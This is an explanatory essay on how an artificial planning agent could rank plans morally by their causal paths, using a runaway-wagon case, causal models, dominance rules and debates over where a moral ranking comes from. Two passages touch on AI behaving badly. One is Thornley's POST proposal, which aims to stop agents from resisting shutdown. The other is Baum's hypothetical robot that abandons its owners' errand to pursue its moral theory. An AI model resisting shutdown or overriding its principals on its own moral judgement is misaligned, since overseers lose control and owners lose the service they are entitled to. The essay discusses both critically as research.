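# How an Artificial Agent Could Rank Its Plans Morally by Their Causal Paths

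## What is a causal path, and why rank paths instead of results?

An artificial agent that plans predicts what would follow from each action it could take, then chooses one. The simplest method is to compare results, by scoring the state of the world each plan would lead to and choosing the plan with the highest score. The agent could instead compare causal paths, which are the whole courses of events the plans would set going, including what happens to people along the way and what causes it. One plan is then morally preferable to another when its path ranks higher in a moral ordering, which runs from morally worse paths to morally better ones. The ordering may leave some pairs of paths unranked.

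"Causal path" has no standard meaning in ethics, and no founding text sets out this definition, which draws on several fields. Moral philosophers have long argued over whether it matters how a death comes about or only that someone dies. Causal modelling, which statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers all work on, offers a precise way to describe what causes what. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, study preferences over whole sequences of states and actions, and AI safety researchers borrow from their work. The definition also draws on machine ethics, which *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes as the problem of ethical reasoning by computational systems.

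Even the term "morally preferable" tends to go undefined. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses it in passing, saying that rescuing a person from the water sooner is morally preferable to doing it later. This example shows why results may not be enough to rank plans. The person ends up alive on dry land in both cases, but the quicker rescue is better because it spares them suffering along the way.

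### A runaway wagon and four plans

Suppose a runaway wagon is heading for five workers who cannot get off the track. A rail controller, which is a computer program, can operate the points (the movable rails that steer a train), a motorised cart and a remote brake. It has time to carry out only one plan.

| Plan | What the controller does | What follows | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing | The wagon kills the five | 5 |
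| Divert | Switches the points | The wagon enters a siding and kills one worker there, as a side effect | 1 |
| Block | Pushes a cart with one worker inside into the wagon's way | The occupied cart stops the wagon; the worker in it dies, as a means of saving the five | 1 |
| Brake | Signals the remote brake | With probability 0.7 the brake works and nobody dies; otherwise the five die | 1.5 |

The figure for Brake is an average over what might happen: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

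Everitt, Hammond and colleagues begin their series of posts *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* with a thin definition of an agent as a goal-directed system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. The controller is an agent in this sense. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) uses the form of plan common in computer science. A state is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions and effects, and a plan is a series of actions, each applied to the state produced by the previous one. A plan can also be a rule for reacting to events, such as "brake, and divert if the brake fails". The controller doesn't have time to follow that rule. If it did, expected deaths would drop to 0.3, lower than for any of the four plans in the table.

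The case is related to the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In her version, the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five people and towards one. In a later version, a bystander can do the same by pulling a lever. Counting deaths ranks Divert and Block equally, but many people reject that ranking. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) discusses a variant in which the side track loops back to the main line, so the trolley stops short of the five only because it hits the man on the loop. Citing Mikhail (2007), the paper reports that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible there than when the side track leads away, although the deaths are the same. The loop is a milder case than Block because nobody is pushed, but in both cases hitting one person is what saves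 the others. Philosophers disagree about whether a death used as a means is worse than a death as a side effect, and a definition of "preferable" that could not express the difference would unintentionally rule out the view that it is.

### What a causal model adds

The controller needs a causal model to express the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes the basic kind as a set of variables, with an equation for each variable that depends on others. In its example of a gas grill, the height of the flame equals the gas level multiplied by 1 if someone has pressed the igniter and by 0 if nobody has. The equations can be drawn as a diagram, with an arrow into each variable from those in its equation.

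A diagram for Divert and Block needs five variables, each with the value 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not. *D* stands for the controller diverting the wagon and *B* for its pushing the cart. *S* is the death of the worker in the siding, *C* is the wagon crushing the occupied cart, and *F* is the death of the five. The equations are *S* = *D*, *C* = *B* and *F* = 1 − max(*D*, *C*). In words, the siding worker dies if the controller diverts, the wagon crushes the cart if the controller pushes it, and the five die unless one of those two things gets in the way. So two arrows leave *D*, one to *S* and one to *F*, while on the other side a single chain runs from *B* to *C* to *F*. (Crushing the cart and killing the worker inside count here as one event. That is a modelling choice, and a contestable one.)

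An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value, leaves the other equations alone and solves the model again. Suppose the controller diverts, and we set *S* to 0, as if the worker in the siding had jumped clear. Nothing else changes, and the five still live. If the controller instead pushes the cart, as in Block, and we set *C* to 0, as if the wagon had missed it, the five die. The rescue in Block therefore depends on the collision that kills, while the rescue in Divert would succeed without the death, and counting the dead doesn't capture this difference.

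The same operation yields the simplest test of causation. An event is a but-for cause of an effect if both happened and the effect would not have happened without the event. Dennis and Fisher give the version used in HERA, a machine-ethics program, which changes the event from true to false, removes whatever mechanism produced it, and checks whether the effect disappears. Diverting passes as a cause of the death in the siding. Waiting also passes as a cause of the five deaths, since the five would have lived had the controller diverted, so anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die must base that distinction on something other than this test. The test also gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have produced the same effect in the absence of the first.

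Whether a causal model can distinguish two plans depends on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern writes the ordinary trolley case with one action variable *A* and two equations, *O*₁ = 1 − *A*, so that the five die if nobody pulls the lever, and *O*₂ = *A*, so that the one dies if somebody does. These equations are enough for Halpern's purpose, but they also describe Block if *A* stands for pushing the cart. Distinguishing the two plans requires another variable for the collision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one thing is a direct cause of another only relative to a set of variables, because a variable added later may lie between them. In a comment on Hammond, Everitt and colleagues' *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, a reader worries that an AI system might divide the world into different variables from the ones people use. The reply grants that causality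 depends on the frame in this way, and adds that ordinary language has the same problem.

Programs without a causal model can misjudge what an agent has caused. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, criticise two shortcuts in machine ethics. One treats death as an intrinsic effect of the action "pull the lever", which makes pulling it roughly equivalent to shooting someone. The other compares the state of the world before and after the action and attributes every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people before the trolley changes track, this comparison attributes the death to whoever is at the lever. It can also wrongly blame the rail controller. If someone murders the siding worker just before the wagon arrives, five people are alive and one is dead at the end, exactly as in plain Divert, but diverting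 killed nobody. Sarmiento and colleagues would have the action change only the trolley's movement and use a causal mechanism to establish who dies and from what cause.

### Histories and routes

In one of its two senses, a "causal path" is a history, the whole sequence of states and actions that follows from a choice. Machine-learning papers usually call this a "trajectory", which *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) defines as any sequence of state-action pairs. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) builds its histories from observations and actions instead. This difference could matter morally, because a death that no sensor detects is part of a sequence of states but may leave no trace in a sequence of observations.

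The other meaning, used in the literature on causal diagrams, is a route, the chain of causes that links an action to one particular effect. Textor and Liśkiewicz (2012), in *Adjustment Criteria in Causal Diagrams*, call a path from one variable to another causal if every arrow on it points away from the starting variable. By that definition *B* → *C* → *F* is a causal path, and it is the route by which Block saves the five. The path *S* ← *D* → *F* connects the siding worker's death to the fate of the five, but it is not causal because its first arrow points toward *S*. This is how the diagram shows that the worker's death does not help anyone.

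A history covers everything that would happen if the controller took a plan, while a route covers only how a particular death or rescue would come about. One history can contain several routes, and Divert's contains one to a death and another to a rescue. But knowing the history isn't always enough to identify the routes. Suppose a log records that the controller signaled the brake and the wagon stopped. Whether the signal made any difference depends on what the wagon would have done without it, which a log of events doesn't record.

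So we can rank histories as they stand if we care about quick rescues or kept promises, but we also need a causal model if we care whether a death served as a means. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022) observes that people commonly ask about permissibility in causal terms, such as whether the agent's action was a sufficient cause. Everitt and colleagues count harm and intention among the concepts that build on causality.

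Someone can rank paths without caring how a result comes about. A person who thinks that only the number of dead matters can use an ordering that ignores everything in a path except how many people die, and Divert and Block tie again. But a ranking of death counts cannot reproduce every ranking of paths, since it can never put Divert above Block. A defender of ranking results may reasonably answer that a full description of the result should include how it came about, but then the two approaches differ in little but name. Ranking paths takes more work, because there are many more paths than end states and the controller has to predict them.

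Brake can lead to more than one history. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, an agent's behaviour and its environment together determine the probability of each history, and preferences are defined over the resulting probability distributions. Comparing Brake with Divert then requires a rule for ranking these distributions. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines the quality of an action as the sum of the values of its histories, each weighted by its probability. At one point lost per death, Brake scores −1.5 and Divert −1. (Brake would have scored higher than Divert if the brake had worked with a probability above 0.8.) *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a paper on the obligations of autonomous vehicles, includes a much stricter comparison, under which one set of histories ranks at least as high as another only if every history in the first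 is worth at least as much as every history in the second. By this standard, Brake still ranks above Wait, since even its bad outcome is no worse than five deaths, but it ranks neither above nor below Divert.

### Preferable, best and permissible

"Preferable" compares only two plans. Brake is preferable to Wait under either of those rules, but it is not the best plan on expected deaths, because Divert and Block both rank higher. Those two tie for best if only deaths count. If a death used as a means also lowers a plan's rank, Divert alone is best.

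A plan is permissible if no moral principle rules it out, even if it ranks no higher than any other plan. A principle against using a death as a means excludes Block but leaves the other three plans, including Wait, under which the most people die. A principle against any action that kills someone excludes both Block and Divert. A principle against accepting any risk of a death would exclude all four. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* treats obligations in this yes-or-no way. It identifies each obligation with a set of action sequences, and the agent conforms by following any sequence in the set.

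Under some principles, "permissible" means almost the same as "best". Sarmiento and colleagues list moral principles that researchers have turned into code, each stated as a condition under which an action is impermissible. As they word it, act utilitarianism forbids an action if another has better consequences overall, so only Divert and Block are permissible. The principle of least bad consequence forbids an action if its worst consequence is the worst of any available action. Their framework doesn't account for chance, but if we extend the principle to Brake, it forbids both Brake and Wait because each could end with five dead, even though Brake would probably save everyone.

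An ordering is still useful when every available plan breaks some rule. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that watches a person walking towards danger and compares the places where it could step in. They tested it with Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and the robot's own survival third, though they acknowledge the laws' obvious shortcomings. Under the first law, one task is preferable to another if it keeps the person further from the danger. They used model checking, which searches every case a model allows, to cover all the ways of ranking two or three candidate tasks. They verified that whenever the robot chose a task that broke the third law, every alternative broke the first or the second. The proof shows only that the program follows its ordering, and they say they did not check the ordering against the values of the people the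 robot is meant to serve.

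## When is one plan morally preferable to another?

Whether one plan is morally preferable to another depends on the formal properties of the moral ordering, regardless of who supplies it. The basic relation is "at least as good as". Plan A ranks above plan B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. The plans tie if each is at least as good as the other, and they are unranked if neither is.

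An ordering is transitive if A is at least as good as C whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C. People can easily violate transitivity when they judge plans in pairs. Suppose an engineer ranks Divert above Block because Divert doesn't use anyone, Block above Brake because Block has fewer expected deaths, and Brake above Divert because signalling a brake never kills anybody. Each judgement has a reason, but together they form a cycle, so whichever plan the controller picks, another ranks above it. If the controller compares plans two at a time and keeps the winner, its final choice will depend on which two it compares first.

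### Unranked pairs

An ordering is complete if it ranks every pair of plans, counting ties as rankings, and completeness is easier to give up. Someone might be unable to rank Brake against Divert because a gamble with five lives and the certain death of one person seem too different to weigh. We can test whether the plans are tied or unranked by slightly improving one of them. If the siding worker's death were quick instead of lingering, Divert would be a little better, which would break a tie. If the person still can't rank the two plans, the original plans weren't tied.

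Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, illustrates the pattern with ice cream. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Giving each flavour a single number can't represent these preferences, because pistachio's number would have to equal both mint's number and the higher number for mint with chips.

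Gaps in the ordering may also leave no best plan. A plan is best if it is at least as good as every alternative. It meets the weaker condition of being unbeaten if no alternative ranks above it. The two conditions are equivalent when the ordering is complete. But if Brake and Divert are unranked relative to each other and both rank above Wait, then none of the three is best, and Brake and Divert are both unbeaten. As long as the ordering is transitive and the number of plans is finite, at least one plan is unbeaten. The ordering doesn't rank any unbeaten plan above another, so the designer has to add a way to choose between them, such as a default, a random draw or a request to a human operator.

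A series of choices can exploit these gaps. Someone holding mint with chips could swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and finish with a flavour she ranks below the one she gave up. Decision theorists call this a money pump when the agent ends up paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley answers that an agent can make a plan and stick to it, so that it refuses the plain mint after giving up the mint with chips. Some philosophers consider this irrational because they think a preference between two options shouldn't depend on what happened earlier. Thornley replies that an engineer only needs such an agent to be possible. The objection also has less force against an ordering of whole histories, because that ordering ranks the past along with what follows.

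### A ranking with gaps on purpose

Thornley wants to use such gaps to stop AI agents from resisting shutdown. In this proposal, two histories have the same length if someone shuts the agent down after the same number of time steps in each. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of same-length histories and no preference between any two histories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".

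If an agent ranked a short history and a long one as exactly tied, any improvement to one would make the agent prefer it, so the agent might resist shutdown to get the long history or seek shutdown to get the short one. With a gap, a small improvement need not create a preference, and the gap Thornley proposes is much wider than the one between ice creams. Adding raisins to the mint would be enough to make Thornley prefer pistachio, but no improvement or worsening, however large, gives a POST agent a preference between histories of different lengths. Thornley notes a parallel in Bader's same-number utilitarianism, on which we can compare two populations morally only if they contain the same number of people.

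This would be hard to accept as a moral ordering. Suppose the controller's operators shut it down after 100 steps in Wait's history and after 101 in Divert's. The two histories are then unranked because their lengths differ, although four more people die in one of them, and they would still be unranked if the difference were four thousand. But Thornley is proposing a safety measure, which should work even in an agent whose same-length preferences are bad, such as one that only wants more paperclips. Thornley also defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it would choose it every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. A moral gap between Brake and Divert doesn't by itself imply that the controller should choose between them at random.

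A POST agent could still act sensibly on the railway. Thornley proves that POST, combined with some other conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. The agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. If shutdown could come at any step under either plan, a controller of this kind that prefers fewer deaths among trajectories of the same length would choose Divert over Wait.

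### From histories to plans

If the result of every action is certain, each plan leads to one history, and a ranking of histories is already a ranking of plans. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020) work in this setting in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*. They judge whole plans because a single decision may make no sense out of context. In their example, a robot wants Frank, the elderly man it looks after, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie and tell him that it will be decommissioned unless he stays healthy. A user who dislikes the robot's plan can suggest another. The program then works out the alternative, checks both plans against a moral principle and explains how they differ. Under a rule against intrinsically bad actions, lying makes a plan impermissible and begging doesn't, but this kind of yes-or-no verdict can't rank two permissible plans.

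Brake, with its two possible histories, needs a further rule. The table applies four such rules to the controller's plans, counting only deaths.

| Rule | What it requires besides a ranking of histories | Brake and Wait | Brake and Divert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Probabilities, and a numerical value for each history | Brake higher | Divert higher |
| Stochastic dominance | Probabilities | Brake higher | Unranked |
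| Worst case | Nothing | Tied | Divert higher |
| Horty's dominance | A list of what other agents might do | Brake higher | Unranked |

Expected value, the probability-weighted sum, ranks every pair of plans, but calculating it requires knowing how much worse one history is than another, not just their order. If each death counts as −1, Divert scores −1 and ranks above Brake, which scores 0.3 × −5 = −1.5. But if five deaths were only three times as bad as one, Brake would score 0.3 × −3 = −0.9 and rank above Divert, even though the order of the histories hadn't changed. Assigning numbers is harder still when a plan carries only a small risk of something that a moral principle forbids.

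Stochastic dominance compares plans by the probabilities of their outcomes, without giving those outcomes numerical values. One plan dominates another if, for every level of badness, it is at least as likely to produce a result no worse than that level, and for at least one level it is more likely. For any limit from zero to four deaths, Brake has a 0.7 chance of staying within it and Wait has no chance. Both plans are certain to keep deaths to five or fewer, so Brake dominates Wait. Neither Brake nor Divert dominates the other, because Brake is more likely to keep deaths to zero (0.7 against 0) but less likely to keep them to at most one (0.7 against 1). Anyone who agrees that fewer deaths are better can accept these verdicts without deciding how much worse five deaths are than one.

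The worst-case rule turns the principle of least bad consequence into a ranking, with Divert and Block on top and Brake tied with Wait. That tie is hard to defend, since signalling the brake might save everyone and can't make anything worse. We could break the tie by comparing the next-worst histories, which would put Brake ahead of Wait. The rule would still rank Brake below Divert even if the brake worked 999 times in 1,000.

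### Horty's dominance rule

In *Agency and Obligation* (1996), the philosopher John Horty adapted a dominance ordering from the study of choice under uncertainty to rank actions without probabilities. He later used this ordering in his book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). According to Paul McNamara's review, *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*, Horty avoids expected value because he thinks probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless, especially when outcomes depend on what other agents choose.

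His framework represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. A history is one complete path through the tree. At any moment several histories are still possible, and an agent acts by narrowing them down to a smaller set. Each history has a fixed number that reflects its rank, so any two histories can be compared, but some actions can't be ranked against each other.

Horty rejects the idea that an agent ought to do whatever it does in the best history still open to it. Suppose you can keep $5 or bet it, and the bet leaves you with either $10 or nothing. In the best history you bet and win, so this idea implies that you ought to bet, although you have no control over whether you win. The same idea would make the controller choose Brake even if the brake worked only one time in a million.

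He builds his own rule in two steps. The first is the strict comparison from *Algorithmic Ethics*, which checks every history in one set against every history in the other. It can fail to rank a plan above one that is clearly worse. For example, an operator in another town might release a second wagon, which would kill six people whatever the controller does. Divert then leads to one death or seven, and Wait to five or eleven. Seven is worse than five, so the strict comparison leaves the plans unranked, even though diverting saves four lives either way.

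The second step deals with this by holding fixed what other agents do. One action weakly dominates another if it leads to a set of histories at least as good as the other's for every combination of choices the other agents could make. It strongly dominates the other if the other doesn't also weakly dominate it. Divert now ranks above Wait because it is better whether or not the operator releases the second wagon.

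To apply the rule to Brake, suppose the brake works only if a maintenance worker has connected it. If the worker has, Brake leads to no deaths, Divert to one and Wait to five. If not, Brake and Wait both lead to five deaths and Divert still leads to one. Brake dominates Wait because it is better in one case and no worse in the other. Neither Brake nor Divert dominates the other, because Brake is better if the worker has connected the brake and worse otherwise.

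Horty's rule differs from stochastic dominance, which considers only how likely each result is. For example, two brakes might be on different circuits, with a signaller who leaves exactly one circuit live and picks the north one 70 percent of the time. Stochastic dominance ranks the north brake higher because it is more likely to save everyone. Under Horty's rule neither brake dominates, because each is better when its circuit is live.

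Horty calls an action optimal if no other available action strongly dominates it, which makes it unbeaten in the sense above. An agent ought to bring something about if every optimal action guarantees it. If only deaths count, the controller's optimal plans are Divert, Block and Brake. The controller therefore ought to do something other than wait, but this doesn't mean the controller ought to save the five, because Brake is optimal and doesn't guarantee that they live.

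McNamara objects that Horty's rule leaves too few obligations. Suppose you have promised to be somewhere and can only get there by driving. Another driver could run a red light and kill you, so driving doesn't dominate staying at home, and under the rule you have no obligation to keep the appointment. McNamara concludes that in ordinary uncertainty we must supplement or replace dominance, and that nobody has yet worked out how. Likewise, however reliable the controller's brake becomes, Horty's rule never ranks Brake above Divert as long as the brake could fail.

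McNamara also points out that, by Horty's definition, a set containing histories of different values is not at least as good as itself, because its worse histories fall short of its better ones. This applies to Brake if the brake fails by pure chance. We could stipulate that every plan is as good as itself, but two identical brakes with the same prospects would still count as unranked, when a tie seems the obvious answer.

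The rule can also account for what the agent knows. In *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, Broersen and Ramírez Abarca use an ordering of histories to rank only the actions that an agent can knowingly perform. Suppose the controller has two unlabelled buttons, one of which would stop the wagon. The controller can stop the wagon, but can't knowingly do so. The paper defines both an objective and a subjective "ought", so that one can separate what would have been best from what the controller could be expected to do.

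### Ideal plans and locally optimal plans

Another approach ranks forecasts, which already include uncertainty. *Logical Foundations of Government Policy* (2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user FCCC, defines a forecast as a description of everything that might happen, with a degree of belief attached to each statement. An empirical model gives the forecast that would result from attempting a plan, and a moral rule picks out the best forecasts from any set. A plan is ideal if its forecast is among the best of all feasible forecasts, so that no feasible forecast is better. This avoids the problem of extending a ranking of histories to plans, but only by requiring a moral rule that can already rank uncertain prospects. FCCC also treats any two forecasts as either ranked or equivalent. If some pairs were unranked, a plan could have no better alternative without being at least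 as good as all the others, and we would have to decide which condition "ideal" meant.

FCCC treats a plan as a set of smaller plans. A plan is subset-dominant if removing parts never leads to a better forecast, and superset-dominant if adding parts never does. A plan with both properties is locally optimal. FCCC compares such a plan to a peak in a mountain range, where steps forward add parts to the plan and steps backward remove them. Walking only forward or only backward never leads higher, but there may be a taller peak elsewhere.

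Brake is a plan of this kind. Removing its one action gives Wait, which is worse, and the controller has no time to add anything. Brake is therefore locally optimal, but it isn't ideal on expected deaths, because Divert has fewer. To get from Brake to Divert, the controller would have to replace its action with another, so a program that improves its plans only by adding or deleting steps could get stuck at Brake.

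FCCC calls a plan aligned if we could make it ideal by adding to it. If the controller had time for two actions, its best plan would be to brake, and divert if the brake failed. Braking alone would then be aligned but no longer locally optimal. Part of an ideal plan can also do harm when the rest is missing, which FCCC illustrates with prison sentences. If longer sentences make prisoners more likely to reoffend, shortening them looks like an improvement, but an ideal system might rehabilitate prisoners so well that longer sentences did good.

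Parts of different ideal plans may not work together. FCCC describes Robinson and Crusoe stranded on an island, where the best outcome is for one to hunt while the other builds a shelter. Robinson builds in one ideal plan and Crusoe builds in another, but if both build, nobody hunts and they starve.

### Should an action be judged by what the agent would do next?

These examples raise the question of whether an agent should take the first step of the best available plan if it wouldn't carry out the rest. Philosophers have argued over this since the 1970s.

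The standard case is Professor Procrastinate. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's version (1986), an editor invites the professor to review a book. The best outcome, which we can give a value of 10, is that she accepts and writes the review. If she declines, someone less qualified will write it, for a value of 5. The worst outcome, with a value of 0, is that she accepts and never writes it. She could write the review, but if she accepted she would keep putting it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to Holly Goldman (1978). PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the general pattern, in which doing something well is best, not doing it is second best, and doing it badly is worst, but the agent would do it badly.

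Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do whatever is part of the best series of actions she could perform over her life. That series has a value of 10 and begins with accepting, so the professor ought to accept. Actualists compare what would actually happen after each action. Accepting would lead to a value of 0 and declining to a value of 5, so she ought to decline. Both sides can agree that she is able to write the review, but they disagree about whether writing it is relevant to today's decision, given that she wouldn't do it.

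The main objection to possibilism is that acting on its verdict can bring about the worst outcome. If the professor accepts because she ought to, nobody gets a review. The verdict would be the same if someone's life depended on the review, however certain it was that she wouldn't write it. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write. They agree that a friend who knows her well should tell her to decline, but deny that this makes declining her obligation. Fred Feldman compares the friend to someone dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

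The main objection to actualism is that it lets people off too easily. The professor escapes an obligation only because she is disposed to behave badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harsher example, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. Actualists must say that he ought to kill someone today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. They reply that ignoring what he would do tomorrow leads to nine more deaths.

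Jackson and Pargetter defend a version of actualism in which the answer depends on which options we are comparing. The professor ought to decline if the options are accepting and declining, but she ought to accept and write if the options are whole courses of action. She can't do both, but they point out that if she did accept and write, accepting would no longer lead to nothing, so she wouldn't have been obliged to decline. Their view implies that she ought to accept and write even though it isn't true that she ought to accept, which violates a principle that many logicians of obligation find obvious.

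Douglas Portmore (2011) takes an intermediate position, which he calls securitism. A course of action counts as an option only if the agent could now have intentions and attitudes that would lead her to carry it out. The professor ought to accept and write the review if a firm decision today would get it written, even if she is about to accept with no intention of writing. She ought to decline if no decision she could make today would get it written. The attitudes must also be permissible, so nobody is obliged to get themselves to eat a healthy dinner by adopting the irrational belief that their life depends on it.

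Critics reply that securitism still excuses people whose bad dispositions are strong enough, and can even require terrible acts. In a case adapted from Jacob Ross (2012), kidnappers will corrupt a good woman named Sally through no fault of her own. Nothing she can intend today would ensure that she kills nobody in five years, and the best she can secure now is killing exactly one person. When the day comes, however, she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Portmore's view therefore prescribes today that she kill one person in five years, but forbids that killing when the time comes. Its defenders answer that we should plan around future conduct we can't yet control, as we do with other people's conduct.

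Most contributors to this debate assume there is a fact about what the professor would do. If there is only a probability *p* that she would write, accepting has an expected value of 10*p*, which is higher than that of declining when *p* is above 0.5. *Probabilism* proposes a solution meant to fit the view that freedom requires an open future, and claims to resolve the conflict between the intuitions behind actualism and possibilism.

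The controller can face the professor's problem too. Suppose it has time for two actions, but after it signalled the brake, a fault in its program would keep it checking the brake sensor. It would then never switch the points, although it would still have control of them. Signalling the brake is the first step of the best plan, which has 0.3 expected deaths. Because of the fault, signalling would lead to 1.5 expected deaths, while diverting at once would lead to 1. A possibilist would have the controller signal the brake, and an actualist would have it divert. For Portmore, the answer depends on whether the controller could commit itself now to switching the points if the brake failed. If the fault would override any such commitment, then on his view the controller should divert.

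## Where does the moral ranking come from?

The rules in the previous section all take a ranking of histories as given. This makes the definition look circular. If "morally preferable" means "higher in the moral ordering", and the moral ordering is the one that puts morally preferable histories higher, an engineer can't use the definition to decide whether the controller should divert the wagon or signal the brake. The definition is useful only if someone identifies the ordering in some other way.

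*Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) leaves the moral standard unspecified in its definition of an ethical agent. An agent is ethical relative to a moral standard X that comes from outside, and it is more ethical the larger the share of its behaviour that is consistent with X. If X forbids killing as a means, for example, a controller that chooses Block violates it. The moral ranking therefore depends entirely on the choice of X. Under Baum's working criterion, a standard is acceptable in theory if someone can defend it within a seriously discussed moral theory, which is an easy condition to meet. Philosophers seriously discuss theories on which Divert and Block rank equally and theories on which Block ranks far lower, so the same controller could be perfectly ethical by one acceptable standard and unethical by another.

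Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that engineers can't avoid this question by having a program learn from examples of good conduct, as they sometimes hope to. Someone must still decide which expert the program should imitate, and whether to leave out the behaviour of sociopaths and fundamentalists. An engineer who trains the controller on the decisions of "good" signallers has already used a moral ranking to pick the signallers.

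### Moral facts

Perhaps the right ordering is the one that is true regardless of what anyone thinks. The best argument for this is that everyone could be wrong. If a whole town thought the siding worker's life was worthless because he was a foreigner, an ordering built from the town's opinions would contain the same mistake. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point to humanity's moral track record and warn that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

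The difficulty is finding out what the moral facts are. Dale and Saad discuss a family of arguments that use the evolutionary origin of our values to cast doubt on them. If you believed that baobab trees were native to Australia, and then discovered that someone had given you a pill to make you believe it, your belief might still be true, but you would no longer have any reason to hold it. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that our values are in a similar position. Natural selection largely shaped them, and we have no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those truths.

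In its most ambitious form, the argument implies that we can't even reasonably guess the correct values. Telling a machine to follow "whatever the true moral theory endorses" wouldn't help, because our decision to give that instruction also rests on our values. Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial. They note that it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a large part of what we believe. Narrower versions are harder to dismiss. For example, Greene (2014) claims that values based on duties and prohibitions are less justified than values based on consequences, which would weaken the case for ranking Block below Divert.

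Even if we knew the moral facts for certain, we might not know how to build the controller. Baum imagines that flaming letters in the sky confirm a moral theory, and that engineers build it into every robot. A family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, but the robot leaves for good to build wells, because the theory requires robots to help the people in greatest need. Morality is one source of demands on a machine, alongside the law and its owner's instructions, and Baum doesn't assume that morality always overrides the others.

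### A single moral theory

A designer could pick one theory, such as act utilitarianism, without claiming to know that it is true. This has practical advantages, because an explicit theory gives consistent verdicts, and other people can inspect it and predict what the controller will do. Gabriel notes that some theories are also easier to build in than others. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward over time, which closely resembles maximising happiness, while it is less obvious how to make such a system respect rights. We should be suspicious of this convenience, because a theory being easy to program is no evidence that it is true.

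The main objection is that every available moral theory has reasonable opponents. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that no moral theory has enough support to serve as an agreed foundation. A controller that only counted deaths would impose the designer's view on people who think pushing an occupied cart in front of a wagon is murder.

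### The judgement of idealised people

Another possible source is the ranking people would give if they had all the relevant information and reasoned well. This corrects for ignorance and muddled thinking without requiring moral facts that hold independently of anyone's attitudes. It also offers a reply to Street's argument. Street herself defends a view of this kind, on which moral facts result from applying a procedure to people's actual attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Nobody thinks the origins of our table manners show we are wrong about etiquette, because our attitudes settle what good manners are.

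However, the idealisation may not produce agreement. Readers of the trolley problem already know every relevant fact about it, and they have disagreed for decades. The designer also has to decide what counts as ideal. If the ideal includes only information and logical consistency, a well-informed and consistent sadist qualifies. If it includes compassion or fairness, the designer has used moral judgement to choose the judges, which makes the method circular again.

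### The preferences of actual people

Asking people what they think is much easier than solving moral philosophy. Dale and Saad point out that social scientists have established methods for measuring preferences and that machine learning can extract preferences from data. Combining the preferences of everyone affected also seems fair when people disagree.

Baum and Slavkovik reply that this only moves the moral question somewhere else. Someone must still decide who has a say, how to measure their preferences and how to combine them. Suppose 100 residents rank three of the controller's plans:

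| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Brake | Divert | Block |
| 30 | Divert | Block | Brake |
| 25 | Block | Divert | Brake |

If the plan with the most first choices wins, the controller should signal the brake. But 55 residents prefer Divert to Brake and 75 prefer Divert to Block, so the same opinions make Divert the winner if we compare the plans in pairs. The result could also change if only the workers on the site voted, since the five on the line would have good reason to oppose a brake that might fail.

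Another objection is that majorities can be wrong. What people prefer is a fact about them, and as Gabriel argues, facts about what people do or believe can't settle what anyone ought to do. Gabriel suggests looking for fair principles, which people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection, rather than for the true ones. This seems the most promising approach for a machine that acts for a whole community, though people will also disagree about what is fair.

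### What a usable ranking needs

The philosopher William D'Alessandro sets out three conditions that a system must meet to count as morally aligned, whatever the source of its rules. He calls them applicability, guidance and morality.

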